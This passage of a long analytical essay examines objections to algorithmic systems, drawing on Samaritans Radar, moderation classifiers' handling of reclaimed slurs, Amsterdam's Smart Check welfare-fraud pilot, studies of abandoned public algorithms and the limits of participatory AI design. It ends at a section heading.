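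Samaritans closed Radar permanently on 10 March 2015 and deleted its data. Catherine Johnstone, the chief executive, said it was "not the right online tool", according to Civil Society's *Samaritans closes Twitter monitoring app permanently* (2015). People at a workshop the charity held later that year generally favoured helping indirectly, by making sure people worried about a friend could find advice, Privacy International's *Samaritans test online app to identify those in need of help* reports.

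The critics had no formal power. Short petitioned Twitter, which could have cut off the app's access to tweets, but only 1,253 people signed. The critics did have the kind of leverage that the bargaining argument describes, because a suicide prevention charity can hardly run a service that drives away the people it exists to help. An agency that screens benefit claimants would have much less to fear from the claimants' disapproval.

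### What better accuracy would have changed

Radar made a lot of mistakes. The political journalist Isabel Hardman received an alert about a tweet that used one of the phrases figuratively. She joked in *Good Samaritans or sinister surveillance?* that she would now get an alert whenever a politician warned of "electoral self-harm". The regulator noted media reports that only 4% of alerts were genuine.

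A figure that low is not surprising, because when a classifier looks for something rare, most of its alerts will be false. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes a classifier that OpenAI built to moderate text, and reports self-harm in only 0.04% of the user prompts sampled. Suppose the same share of tweets expresses real distress, or 400 in every million. A classifier that caught 90% of those and wrongly flagged 1% of the rest would send 360 genuine alerts and 9,996 false ones, so about 3.5% of its alerts would be genuine. For half of them to be genuine, its false positive rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.036%.

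That problem is hard but technical, and a modern language model that reads the whole tweet would probably do far better than a list of phrases. The table covers the hypothetical case in which the model does the job perfectly.

| Objection to Radar | If every alert were correct | What else might meet it |
|---|---|---|
| It sends alerts about jokes and song lyrics | Disappears | Nothing else needed |
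| It tells stalkers and bullies when someone is vulnerable | Gets worse | The author chooses who receives alerts |
| Followers step in who are unwelcome or unable to help | Remains | The author chooses who receives alerts |
| People censor themselves or leave Twitter | Remains | The author opts in |
| Nobody asked the people it monitors | Remains | The author opts in |
| The charity stores people's flagged tweets | Remains | The charity deletes them |

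The second row is the most awkward for a builder. If 4 alerts in 100 are genuine, a stalker who subscribes has to sort through 96 useless ones to find them. A perfect classifier would send the stalker only the four genuine ones. Improving the app for worried friends would therefore improve it for abusers too, unless the charity could tell the two apart.

### Who decides what an abuse classifier should find

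Samaritans could be right or wrong about whether someone who tweets "help me" is in distress, but whether a post is abusive is partly a matter of judgement. Developers usually measure an abuse classifier's accuracy by how well it agrees with people's labels, so a classifier could score 100% while enforcing the labellers' view of abuse, even if the people it is supposed to protect reject that view.

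Markov and colleagues are unusually open about how such a view got into OpenAI's 2022 classifier, which is now mainly of historical interest. The classifier is based on a taxonomy, a list of the categories it should detect. The category for hateful content covers threats and derogatory stereotypes, but allows neutral mentions of a group and quotations of hateful speech in order to comment on it. None of these definitions mentions a group's own use of a slur that targets it. The team wanted categories that would apply widely, but says that much of its data came from an American context and that it designed the taxonomy to fit that data. Only about 5% of the training examples were not in English.

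People then label examples according to the taxonomy. The team found that vague instructions made annotators fall back on their own judgement, which produced inconsistent labels and hampered the model's training. The team held regular sessions on difficult cases, including those where outside annotators disagreed with OpenAI's own auditors, and used them to make the instructions more precise. When it checked the annotators' work, it treated the auditors' labels as correct. This is a sensible way to get consistent data, but it also means that an annotator whose idea of abuse differs from the company's is counted as wrong.

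When several people label the same post, developers often resolve disagreements by majority vote. Suppose 5% of annotators belong to a minority, and five randomly chosen annotators label each post. The chance that at least three of the five belong to the minority is about 0.1%, so minority annotators would almost always lose the vote on a post they read differently from everyone else.

Markov and colleagues warn that majority voting among annotators may mute the opinions of marginalised people, and call this "doubly grievous" when a system judges those people after excluding their input. They cite a study in which feminist and anti-racist activists systematically disagreed with crowd workers about what was hate speech. They also cite work that kept every annotator's label instead of taking a vote, with results as good or better. As a remedy, they propose testing classifiers robustly for each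 use, but they do not suggest that the excluded people should help decide whether to build a classifier.

Some harm to minorities comes from plain error, and developers can reduce it. Early versions of OpenAI's model confidently classed the phrase "black women." as hateful. People could see that this was wrong without settling a dispute about values. The team added 69,000 artificial examples to teach the model that naming a group is not an insult, and its average score for detecting hate rose from 0.417 to 0.551, on a scale where 1 is perfect.

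### How language models judge reclaimed slurs

Many platforms are now replacing such classifiers with language models that follow a moderation policy written in ordinary words. This should make objections easier to meet, because a forum can change its policy by editing a paragraph. Chance and Chang test whether it does in their audit of reclaimed slurs, a subject on which communities have strong views.

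The researchers used 100 posts for each of three slurs, one aimed at Black people, one at gay men and one at women. At least five members of the targeted community had labelled each post, and the researchers took the majority label as correct. They compared these labels with those from four general-purpose language models, four systems built for moderation, and Perspective, the older service that is about to close.

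Agreement, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is full agreement, ranged from −0.10 to 0.30 across the three slurs together. The systems did worst on the slur against Black people, where nearly every score was below zero and the best was 0.04. About 59% of the posts were reclaimed uses, so a system that always answered "reclaimed" would have been right that often. Only GPT-4o and OpenAI's moderation model were more accurate than that, and only after the researchers had given them definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use. One system, WildGuard, flagged every reclaimed post as harmful.

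When given definitions, Google's Gemma 2 corrected more errors than it introduced, but Llama 3 and WildChat became less accurate. The models also began to repeat the definitions' wording in their explanations, both for posts they judged derogatory and for posts they judged reclaimed. Chance and Chang conclude that definitions alone do not give models the judgement the task needs.

There are good reasons to interpret the scores cautiously. WildGuard's makers designed it to check requests to chatbots, not social media posts. The general-purpose models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may well do better. The comparison was also somewhat unfair to the models, because the annotators had to assume that each post's author belonged to the targeted group, but the models weren't told to do so until the researchers added the definitions.

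That last point matters for more than the scores, because a real moderation system often doesn't know who wrote a post. The same sentence can be affectionate from a gay man and a threat from a stranger, and Chance and Chang note that the text may contain nothing to distinguish them. In that case, a better model of the text would not help. The forum could make its filter more accurate by recording which members are gay or transgender, or by guessing from their other posts, but as with Radar, this could create a new reason to object. Many members might mind it more than losing a post now and then, especially if they have not told their families.

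Chance and Chang recommend automating decisions only where the meaning does not depend on who is speaking, and sending the rest to human reviewers. They also want audits like theirs done before deployment. A forum that followed this advice could still have a filter, but human reviewers would decide the cases its members care most about.

### Who bears the mistakes

Members may also object that the filter's mistakes are unfairly distributed. In an invented example, the forum's users write 990,000 harmless posts in a year, and a minority writes 5% of them, or 49,500. The filter removes 10% of the minority's harmless posts and 2% of everyone else's, perhaps because it misreads the minority's slang.

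| | Minority | Everyone else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless posts | 49,500 | 940,500 | 990,000 |
| False positive rate | 10% | 2% | 2.4% |
| Harmless posts removed | 4,950 | 18,810 | 23,760 |
| Harmless posts removed if both rates are 2% | 990 | 18,810 | 19,800 |

The company might truthfully report that it removes only 2.4% of harmless posts. This overall rate hides a disparity, because the minority wrote 5% of the harmless posts but suffered 21% of the wrongful removals. A member of the minority who writes one harmless post a day would lose about three a month, while anyone else who posts as often would lose about one every seven weeks.

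Suppose the company then improves the filter until both rates are 2%. The minority now loses 990 harmless posts instead of 4,950, and its share of the wrongful removals falls to 5%, the same as its share of the posts. This is a real gain, and a complaint about unequal treatment has been a good reason to demand it. (The company could also have equalised the rates by raising everyone else's to 10%, which would have helped nobody.)

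But equal rates do not show whether the minority wants automatic removal. Some of its members face abuse every day and may accept losing 990 posts in exchange for less of it. Others may believe that no program should remove what they write before a person has read it, even if the program never removed a post by mistake.

### How to tell the two kinds of objection apart

These cases suggest a test that a builder could use before starting work. It consists of asking each objector two questions about a fixed description of the project:

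1. Suppose the system never made a mistake, by your own standard of what a mistake is. Would you accept it?
2. If not, is there a change that would make you accept it and still leave the system doing what the description says?

Someone who answers yes to either question objects to the system's design, while someone who answers no to both objects to its existence. The words "by your own standard" are there to stop developers of abuse classifiers from meeting the first condition by matching their own labels.

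Whether an objection is to a system's design or to its existence depends heavily on how the system is described. If Samaritans had described its project as "helping people in distress online", almost any objection would have been about design, because almost any change would have fitted that description. Every objection would have been about existence if the description had included every detail, down to the list of phrases. A builder who wants to go ahead therefore has a reason to prefer a vague description. The description should at least state whom the system acts on, what it does to them and whether they can decline, since people are being asked to live with these things.

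Radar could fairly be described as an app that, without asking people, tells their followers when their public tweets suggest distress. Hardman's complaint about figurative language passes the first question, and so was about design, because a flawless version would have resolved it. The regulator's concern about stored tweets passes the second, because the charity could have deleted them and still sent alerts. Short's central objection was to the app's existence. It fails both questions, because he would not have accepted a flawless version and the change he wanted, explicit opt-in, contradicts the description.

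He did not object to every system that sends such alerts, and one similar to the kind he would have allowed now exists. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes an optional feature, introduced in May 2026, that lets an adult user name someone whom the company may notify if its automated systems and trained reviewers detect signs of serious risk. Tarre's *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Trusted Contact for adults* (2026) reports that the contact has a week to accept the invitation. This design answers the worries about consent and stalkers, but it reaches fewer people. Radar covered 1.64 million accounts because it did not require their owners' consent, whereas NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026) warns that someone in a crisis may find Trusted Contact hard to set up.

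The forum's filter can be described as a program that hides posts it judges abusive before anyone reads them. A member who complains that it hides reclaimed slurs, or who wants the minority's error rate brought down to everyone else's, objects to the design, because she would accept a filter that fixed the problem. A member who wants a person to read each post before it disappears objects to this filter's existence, although she might be happy with a classifier that only sorted reports for the moderators. The woman at the workshop who wanted more moderators and better blocking tools does not want the filter, however well it works.

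An objection to the design can still be a reason not to build yet. The member who would accept a filter that could recognize reclaimed slurs is asking for something that none of the systems in Chance and Chang's audit could do. The company should count her answer as a no unless it can show her, before launch, a system that does this without a register of who is gay.

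## What happens after deployment when an early objection is overridden?

The people who objected to Samaritans Radar learned about it when it launched. In Amsterdam, a council that represented welfare recipients told the city to drop a scoring system more than a year before it was used on any applicant. The city went ahead, tested the system on real applicants in 2023 and abandoned it that November. It gave journalists its code and test results, so the council's objections can be checked against what happened.

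### How Smart Check worked

Smart Check (*Slimme Check* in Dutch) was a classifier for picking out welfare applications to investigate. *Inside Amsterdam’s high-stakes experiment to create fair welfare AI* (Guo, Geiger and Braun, 2025) describes the procedure the city wanted to improve. A caseworker reads each application and passes suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank records, summon the applicant to city hall and sometimes visit her home unannounced. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing, and an investigation can delay payments that the applicant badly needs.

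The city began designing the model in 2019. It wanted to investigate fewer people, find problems in a larger share of the cases it investigated, and show less bias than its caseworkers. It projected savings of €2.4 million a year. It also wanted to avoid repeating a national scandal in which the Dutch government had used an algorithm to look for fraud in child care benefits and had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or migrants' children. The government resigned over the scandal in 2021.

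Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, a technical analysis from the same journalistic investigation, explains that the model scored each application on 15 features, such as the applicant's assets, previous benefit claims and number of registered addresses. The team left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid stand-ins for them such as postcodes. Applications that scored above 0.56 went for investigation. The model was an explainable boosting machine, which adds up a separate contribution from each feature, so staff could see what had raised a score.

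The model learned from 3,400 past investigations, so if caseworkers had been too quick to suspect one group, it could reproduce that bias. The city admitted that the label "investigation-worthy" was open to interpretation. More than half of the training cases carried that label, but caseworkers flagged only about 7% of welfare recipients, and this mismatch later caused problems.

### What the Participation Council advised

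The Participation Council had up to 15 members, including welfare recipients and people from interest groups, and advised the city on work and income policy. Staff presented Smart Check to it in autumn 2021, and two more meetings followed. "We distrusted it from the start," Anke van der Vliet, a long-standing member, told Guo and colleagues. In March 2022 the council advised the city to stop.

*Slimme Check* (Goelzer, 2024), an account on Openresearch.amsterdam that is more favourable to the city, gives the council's grounds. The council thought the model would discriminate, because the draft used year of birth and so treated age as a sign of fraud. It thought the city would process a lot of personal data to find a few irregular applications. In its letter, the council put the share of fraudulent applications at about 3% and called the algorithm "disproportionate". It also objected that the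 city was using algorithms on citizens' data without transparency or democratic control.

The city changed the design to address the complaint about age, removing age and other variables that might discriminate. That could not resolve the complaint about proportion, which was an objection to having the system at all, because any version would have scored every applicant in order to find a few. But the council could only advise, and the city had approval from its data protection officer, the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission and the consultancy Deloitte. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, doubted that the whole council would ever have supported the idea. He said there was "too much emotion in that group" about the benefits system.

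### Four ways to measure the same bias

In May 2022 the city ran its first model on applications from the previous year. Investigators rechecked the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was 30% more likely to wrongly flag non-Dutch applicants than Dutch ones. It was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women.

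The city also measured the bias of its caseworkers, which is unusual. The caseworkers erred in the opposite direction, wrongly flagging Dutch applicants and women more often.

All of these comparisons depend on a choice about what to measure. Lighthouse Reports worked out four measures for the first model:

| Measure | What it asks | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity | What share of the group does the model flag? | 34.58% | 53.04% |
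| False positive share | What share of the whole group does it flag wrongly? | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| False positive rate | What share of those who need no investigation does it flag? | 25.86% | 43.88% |
| False discovery rate | What share of those it flags need no investigation? | 39.60% | 33.33% |

The model was harder on non-Dutch applicants by every measure except the false discovery rate, which was higher for Dutch applicants because flags on them were more often mistaken. The city chose to equalise the false positive share, reasoning that the harm lay in being investigated without cause and that all groups should bear it equally. It thought the false discovery rate had more to do with efficiency.

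The measures conflict because the groups differ in how many applications investigators consider worth investigating. Call that share *p*. For any group,

false discovery rate ÷ (1 − false discovery rate) = [(1 − *p*) ÷ *p*] × [false positive rate ÷ true positive rate],

where the true positive rate is the share of investigation-worthy applications that the model catches. If two groups have the same false positive rate and the same true positive rate but a different *p*, their false discovery rates must differ. Only a model that made no false positives could escape this.

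The table implies that *p* was about 60% for non-Dutch applicants and 47% for Dutch ones. If the city had cut the non-Dutch false positive share to the Dutch level of 13.70%, and the model had still caught every case it caught before, the non-Dutch false discovery rate would have fallen to about 28%. Its gap with the Dutch rate would have grown from 6 percentage points to nearly 12. Lighthouse Reports found the same pattern when the city corrected the model, as the gap in false positives shrank and the gap in false discoveries grew.

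No calculation can settle which gap matters more, and *p* depends on investigators' judgement. If they were too ready to find fault with non-Dutch applicants, 60% is too high, and some of the flags counted as correct were mistakes.

### The pilot

The team corrected the model by reweighting its training data so that some past cases counted more than others. Among the cases worth investigating, it gave more weight to Western nationals and less to non-Western nationals, and it did the reverse among the other cases. This made features associated with a non-Western nationality weaker signs of a problem.

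The reweighting worked on the old applications. Western and non-Western applicants now had almost the same false positive share, and internal tests suggested that the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. The city claimed in *Researchworthiness*, the project's entry in the Algorithm Register (a public list of government algorithms), that the model chose applications better than staff did and treated groups more equally on almost all sensitive characteristics. But the reweighting had made things worse for full-time parents, whom the first model had already wrongly flagged more often than other people. The city's bias analysis had not looked at whether applicants had children.

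Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who informally advised the city, had warned officials of this kind of problem. He wrote that a model corrected for migrants as a whole might still discriminate against migrant women, or against those in certain postcodes, and that such biases would be hard to detect.

The city then used the model on nearly 1,600 new applications. A flag did not reject anyone, and an employee still checked whether each flagged application deserved a full investigation. Accounts of the results differ:

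| | Lighthouse Reports | Openresearch.amsterdam |
|---|---|---|
| Dates of the pilot | June to August 2023 | April to August 2023 |
| Finding applications worth investigating | Barely better or worse than caseworkers | Appeared better than the old method |
| Wrongful flags | Too many, with more investigations overall | Fewer than before |
| Bias | Against women and Dutch nationals | Inconclusive |

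The disagreement over the dates matters little, since the register gives April to July as the planned period and September as the end. The disagreement about performance is more serious. If the model sent more applications for investigation and the proportion that deserved it barely changed, the number of wrongful investigations went up. Lighthouse Reports has the stronger case because it published the group totals behind its analysis, while the other account gives no figures. But those totals came from the city, which could not fully reproduce some of its own earlier results. Lighthouse Reports also notes that the model had replaced the manual screening during the pilot, so nobody could compare the two on the same applications.

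The training data probably explain the extra investigations. If half of all applications deserve investigation, a score of 0.56 can mean a 56% chance that a given application does. If only 7% deserve it, the same evidence implies a chance of about 9%, and the threshold would have to rise to about 0.94 to represent a 56% chance again. Lighthouse Reports also concludes that the threshold was too low, which would have been easy to fix. It found the reversed bias harder to explain.

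Both accounts may be right about bias. Lighthouse Reports found that the model was 22% more likely to wrongly flag a woman than a man. Suppose the pilot covered 800 men and 800 women and wrongly flagged 80 of the men and 98 of the women. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 15% of the time, so the city could see such a gap and still be unable to tell whether the model discriminated.

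In late November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman responsible for social affairs, ended the pilot because the city could not be sure of preventing discrimination. De Koning had wanted about 12 more months to refine the model.

### Which objections the pilot bore out

The council's general fear of discrimination turned out to be reasonable, because the city still could not rule out discrimination after a correction, several outside reviews and a year of further work. But the details differed from what the council had expected. The pilot did not test the complaint about year of birth, because the city had removed age. The bias ran against women and Dutch nationals, whom caseworkers had also wrongly flagged more often.

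The pilot gave only partial evidence on proportionality. If 3% of the applications were fraudulent, the city processed the data of about 1,550 honest applicants to look for about 50 dishonest ones. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much the search achieves and how much intrusion that benefit can justify. According to figures from Lighthouse Reports, the search achieved very little, which strengthens the council's case. But the council would probably have objected to a more effective model too, and no pilot could show that objection to be wrong.

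The complaint about democratic control concerned the city's conduct, so it would have applied even if the model had worked. Members of the elected city council first heard about Smart Check in March 2023, after years of development. One of them, Elisabeth IJmker of the Green Party, saw that they were "being informed" and not asked to vote. The city did better on transparency, since it listed the model publicly and gave journalists its code when they asked.

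Nobody tested the claim about fundamental rights in court, but it was a serious one. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of a public employment agency, recounts that the District Court of The Hague had ruled in 2020 that SyRI, a national system for detecting welfare fraud, violated the right to private life.

### What a veto in 2022 would have changed

If the council had held a veto in March 2022 and used it, it would have spared the applicants whom the model wrongly flagged, but caseworkers would have wrongly flagged some applicants too. At their usual rate of 7%, they would have sent about 112 of the 1,600 applications for investigation, and more than half of those investigations would probably have found nothing. The veto would therefore have reduced wrongful investigations only by the difference between the model's total and the caseworkers' total.

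The veto would also have saved money. The city estimates that it spent about €500,000 on the project, plus €35,000 for Deloitte, although it had already spent some of this by March 2022. IJmker recalled discussing with a colleague how the money could have paid for staff to make personal contact with people the city was trying to reach.

However, if the objection had stopped the project, the city would have missed much of what it learned. It measured its caseworkers' bias only because it was developing a model to replace their first screening. It also found that a correction that worked on old applications could fail on new ones, which other cities planning a similar model would want to know.

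Most of this did not require putting applicants at risk. The comparison with caseworkers came from work before the pilot, when a flag had no consequences. The city could have tested the corrected model on new applications by scoring them without acting on the scores. A veto limited to use on real applicants would have allowed both the comparison and the test.

The manual process survived in either case. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, said that stopping was "a bit like no decision", because the city went back to a procedure with biases of its own. The city has promised a report on those biases and postponed it several times. Van der Vliet agrees that the old process discriminates and says the council had always said so. But a veto over Smart Check would not have let the council make the city repair that process or build the alternative de Zwart suggested, an algorithm to find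 people who are entitled to welfare but do not claim it.

The council might not have kept a veto for long. On 12 December 2023, within weeks of the decision to stop the pilot, the mayor and aldermen proposed repealing the ordinance that governed the Participation Council (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2024). There is no sign that Smart Check was the reason. Still, a body that the city can abolish gives its members little security against the city, whatever its formal powers.

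### Why organisations abandon systems already in use

Smart Check was one pilot lasting a few months, so it cannot show how often an overridden objection proves right, or whether de Koning's extra year would have produced a fair model. Amsterdam was also unusually careful. Rotterdam told Lighthouse Reports that it had never run code to test whether its fraud model flagged vulnerable groups too often, and it suspended the model only after journalists investigated it. A city that doesn't run such tests could override the same objection and never learn that it was correct. *Applied and Filtered* points out that independent evaluations of deployed public-sector systems remain comparatively scarce.

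In *The Fall of an Algorithm* (2024), Johnson, Moharana and colleagues studied 40 campaigns to get rid of a harmful algorithm, 24 of which had succeeded. They chose well-documented cases from many fields, so these numbers don't show how often such campaigns succeed. Most of the algorithms were already in use when their owners dropped them.

The campaigns tended to go through six phases, which Johnson and colleagues call discovery, diagnosis, dissemination, dialogue, decision and death. Pittsburgh, Pennsylvania, began a predictive policing pilot in February 2017 without telling the public, who could not learn of it until researchers published a paper in October 2018. Students then used a records request to show that the city had not meaningfully consulted the communities it was policing. In June 2020, during the protests over the murder of George Floyd, the students started a petition that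 gathered 3,600 signatures. The city said the pilot had ended, and in September the city council banned predictive policing.

How long it takes to get a deployed system withdrawn or changed depends a lot on whether people know it exists. An American eating disorder charity shut down its chatbot, Tessa, two days after an activist posted screenshots of its harmful advice. Chatbot users can see what it says to them, but people scored by an agency may not know it, and they often need a journalist or a court. Oregon dropped a tool for screening child welfare calls, modelled on one in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, within weeks of a critical news story. In Idaho, lawyers for people whose home care budgets an algorithm had cut spent 2,000 hours and more than $40,000 on experts to win a settlement.

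Redden, Brand and colleagues (2022), in *Automating Public Services*, found similar pressures in 61 paused or cancelled government systems. Of the 31 cancelled after agencies started using them, 17 involved critical media coverage and 18 followed a government review or legal challenge. Only three of the 61 ended during development and nine after a pilot. The other 18 were pre-emptive bans or moratoria, many of them on facial recognition, though some police forces may have tried the technology before the ban. Across all 61, agencies' doubts about effectiveness contributed to 31 cancellations, and civil society criticism or protest contributed to 26.

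Public criticism can end a system, but usually only in combination with something else, and in most cases it fails. Chappidi and Singh studied 91 abandoned systems from a database of 2,109 incidents and controversies, so about 4% of the entries led to abandonment.

### Stopping early and stopping late

Johnson and colleagues describe two American states that planned to use algorithms to decide who should get home care, or how much. Both cases make a useful comparison with Amsterdam.

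| | Missouri | Amsterdam | Arkansas |
|---|---|---|---|
| When it stopped | Before use | After a pilot | About three years after a beneficiary asked for it to be switched off |
| What people knew beforehand | The state published the algorithm for comment | The city consulted an advisory council | Nobody could explain the cuts to those affected |
| Evidence of harm | Trial assessments covering 1,200 patients | Results from nearly 1,600 real applications | Severe cuts to people's hours of care |
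| What ended it | The state's decision after outside criticism | An alderman's decision | A state court |

In Missouri, a coalition of legal aid groups and researchers estimated the effects of the new rules using assessments that home care nurses filled out for it. The coalition found that a large group of residents would face severe cuts and that the algorithm contained logical errors. This case is the best reply to the worry that an early veto means stopping projects on guesswork, because people outside the government produced good evidence before anyone lost care. They had no veto, though, and the state could have ignored them.

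The Missouri coalition's method would not have caught everything in Amsterdam. The coalition could apply published rules to realistic cases and see who lost out. Smart Check looked fair on old applications but went wrong on new ones, so an early test might have wrongly reassured the council.

A decision to stop a system after deployment can draw on better evidence, but people subject to the system are harmed while that evidence accumulates. In most of the cases where a system was stopped after deployment, its owners did not review the decisions it had already influenced. Britain was an exception in 2020, when exam boards withdrew grades that an algorithm had assigned and replaced them with teachers' assessments. Arkansas paid $460,000 to three people whose care it had cut, while hundreds of others in a similar position got nothing.

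Removing an established system is also harder. After the court ruling, officials in Arkansas had to rush to build a new way of allocating care. Vendors can also continue operating elsewhere. Los Angeles police stopped using the predictive policing software PredPol, and a month later the company renamed itself Geolitica. It still had contracts with other cities, and another police technology company bought some of its intellectual property in 2023.

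Stopping a system early avoids these consequences, but the decision is harder to defend because there is no actual harm to point to. The Missouri coalition could cite 1,200 assessments. The Participation Council had a presentation, some meetings and its members' experience of the welfare system, and in March 2022 the city had not yet run the test that showed the first model's bias. If the council had seen that result before giving its advice, it would have had a much stronger case for stopping, and the city would have found the advice harder to set aside.

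## What keeps affected people out of the decision to build?

Amsterdam's Participation Council could at least tell the city to stop. People who help design AI systems rarely get that chance. In *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (2023), Delgado, Madaio and colleagues reviewed 80 research papers about AI projects that used participatory methods. None of the projects let participants rule out AI. All 80 let them influence the user interface, while eight involved them in shaping the system's scope and purpose, and eight let them influence the model itself, such as the threshold at which a classifier acts.

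That zero partly reflects how the researchers chose the papers. They included only those that described the design of an AI system, so a project whose participants persuaded the team not to use AI would probably not have qualified. It is harder to explain in this way why project leaders picked the participants in 74 of the 80 projects, or why only three projects kept community members involved from beginning to end.

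Delgado and colleagues also interviewed 12 of the papers' authors and found that they had scaled back their ambitions. In industry, company leaders set the targets, and one researcher had to "fight more with management" to get participants' interests included. Academics had to publish quickly, find money for their students and fit projects into a semester. One who worked on social welfare pointed out that the law does not let children make decisions, although the system would affect them. Some teams had to accommodate the people paying for the project. Another interviewee admitted that "participatory" often meant two hours of participation, and thought this better than nothing. Delgado and colleagues are less sure, because a token exercise can take the place of a more serious one.

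*Voices in the Loop*, a newer collection, gives a more favourable picture. It maps 131 projects documented up to early 2026, and 85 of them involved people in formulating the problem, which is when they could most easily ask whether to build anything. Only nine involved them in developing the model. But the collection includes only projects with a documented way for people to influence decisions, so these figures do not show what is typical. It also leaves out proposals that residents turned down, so it shows that teams can involve people early, but not that those people could have said no.

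### Money that pays only for a system

Teams usually get funding by promising to deliver something. Bondre, in an essay for the Technical University of Munich, argues that refusing to build seems out of scope when funding, careers and timetables all depend on a technical solution. This can happen even when everyone acts in good faith. Bondre describes research on job placement in Danish municipalities, where data scientists started out assuming they would build an algorithm to profile individuals, but caseworkers thought the real problem was contradictions in how their organisation worked.

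Suppose a foundation gives a university $300,000 to build a tool that predicts which tenants will fall behind on their rent. The budget has $20,000 for workshops and $280,000 for development. At the first workshop, the tenants say they would rather have an emergency rent fund. If the researchers agreed and dropped the tool, they would lose the $280,000 and perhaps two colleagues whose salaries it covers. The tenants would get nothing, because the grant cannot pay anyone's rent. Both sides therefore have a reason to keep discussing the tool's design instead of whether to build it.

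The foundation could avoid this by committing the $280,000 to preventing evictions and deciding what to buy after the workshops. That would suit a foundation better than it would suit a university department whose staff are all data scientists. The researchers who planned pretrial risk assessments dropped them after community organisers refused to help, but they still built a different tool with the same court data.

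### Contracts signed before anyone hears of them

Most public agencies cannot build AI systems themselves, so they buy them, as Saxena, Chambers and colleagues (2025) note in *Emerging Practices in Participatory AI Design in Public Sector Innovation*. Residents may not learn about a purchase until long after the contract is signed. Pittsburgh's predictive policing pilot ran for 20 months before the public could find out about it. An agency can announce that it is considering buying a system without revealing vendors' bids, which it may have good reasons to keep confidential.

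Saxena and colleagues want agencies to write participation into their contracts, for instance by requiring the vendor to hold community workshops. Amsterdam's procurement strategy requires vendors to show how they will engage citizens, although the city was still working out how to judge their answers. Such clauses could improve a system's design, but they come too late to affect the decision to build, because an agency that is writing a contract has already decided to buy. They also make the vendor responsible for consulting residents, and the vendor has little incentive to report that residents don't want its product.

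A law could require the conversation to happen earlier, as the surveillance ordinance in Oakland, California, does. The European Union's AI Act mostly doesn't require this. Bondre cites research that found no explicit requirement for participation in the Act's provisions on risk management or on assessing a system's effects on fundamental rights.

### Whether people know enough to decide

Several researchers whom Delgado and colleagues interviewed saw a lack of technical knowledge as a main obstacle. One said that community members who are not AI experts "do not know how to discuss these issues" until somebody explains what each choice would do. The Milwaukee residents who tried a crime map had no trouble questioning its purpose, but nobody asked them to decide anything about it.

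Schmude, Koesten and colleagues (2024) did ask for a decision in *Better Together?*. They studied a real system that a private company had developed for Austria's public employment agency. It predicted job-seekers' chances of finding work from features such as age, education and nationality, and counsellors would have used its scores to help decide what support each person received. The agency put the system on hold in 2021 after privacy objections, without ever having used it.

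The researchers recruited 43 people with no technical background. Twelve worked alone and 31 in eight groups. They read a mock newspaper article about the system and could then ask for any of 36 printed sheets, each of which answered one question, such as who operates the system. After some exercises about a fictional job-seeker, each group had ten minutes to decide whether the agency should deploy the system. Seven of the eight groups voted no, as did ten of the twelve people who worked alone.

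Details of the model changed some minds. In one group, three of the four members began in favour of the system and ended against it. One of them had seen from the sheets that the system rated men above women and took caring duties into account only for women. People judging a proposal may therefore need to know more than its purpose, in which case somebody has to work out part of the design before asking them.

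The material worked worst for job-seekers, the people it mattered to most. No one in the two groups of current and former job-seekers got more than two of the four exercises right, while everyone in a group of job trainers and their colleagues got all four. One job-seeker said, "I'm too stupid for that." Another compared the sheets to letters from a court, in which she understood every word but not the context. Schmude and colleagues blame the explanations and the mood in the room, and suggest designing such material together with job-seekers.

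The group votes also hid disagreement. Both groups of job-seekers voted no, but in private ballots afterwards four of their eight members said yes. The only group to approve the system was made up of four retired volunteers, three of whom had initially opposed it. One of them said "it won't affect us anymore", and another voted yes while "leaning towards 'no'". The groups decided quickly, with nothing at stake, on a system that was already controversial in Austria. Their votes are decent evidence that lay people can reach a view on whether to deploy a system, but weaker evidence that a group's vote will represent its members' views.

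### Time, and who can spare it

One interviewee in Delgado and colleagues' study thought full participation was impossible, because people would have to come to the office and help make every decision, and then "they don't have a life to live". This is a fair point about design, which involves hundreds of small choices, but a weak reason to keep people out of the decision to build, a single choice that could take a few meetings.

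Paying people for those meetings need not cost much. Schmude and colleagues paid €30 for a group session of up to two hours. At that rate, a 20-person panel meeting monthly for a year would cost €7,200 in fees, about 1.4% of the €500,000 Amsterdam spent on Smart Check. Staff, childcare and interpreters would cost extra, but the total would still be small compared with the cost of the system.

Teams often save time by using stand-ins for affected people. Delgado and colleagues found teachers playing the part of children and actors playing patients. One interviewee recruited colleagues at a technology company to represent the groups they came from. Others asked people to choose between pairs of options and trained a model to predict their choices, so that the model could vote on their behalf. One researcher who did this for a system that allocates resources found that many participants changed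 their priorities during the exercise. Some first wanted resources near their homes, then started to wonder about poverty elsewhere.

All these substitutes are also weak when the question is whether to build. A model trained on choices between two allocations can only pick an allocation, so it cannot reject the system. The technology company's employees might say no, but they work for the organisation that wants to go ahead.

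Fees also do little about the fatigue of people who have given the same answer for years and seen nothing come of it.

### Records with no place for "do not build this"

Pandey and Saxena (2026), in *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb*, trace that problem to how agencies record consultations. An agency can account only for what it has recorded, and it chooses the categories before it meets anyone: how many people attended, what feedback they gave, and which concerns about data security they raised. None of these categories covers a demand not to build the system or a complaint about its purpose. The agency can then truthfully report that it consulted the community, and nothing in the report obliges it to stop the project. Pandey and Saxena call this the "legibility trap" and think that kinder facilitators or better workshops cannot fix it.

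They examined 22 documents about three American programmes, including contracts, evaluations, ordinances and meeting records. In each document, they noted who speaks, which words describe people's contributions and the reasons for decisions, and where the public appears. They also looked for objections that community groups had made elsewhere but officials had left out.

#### Allegheny County

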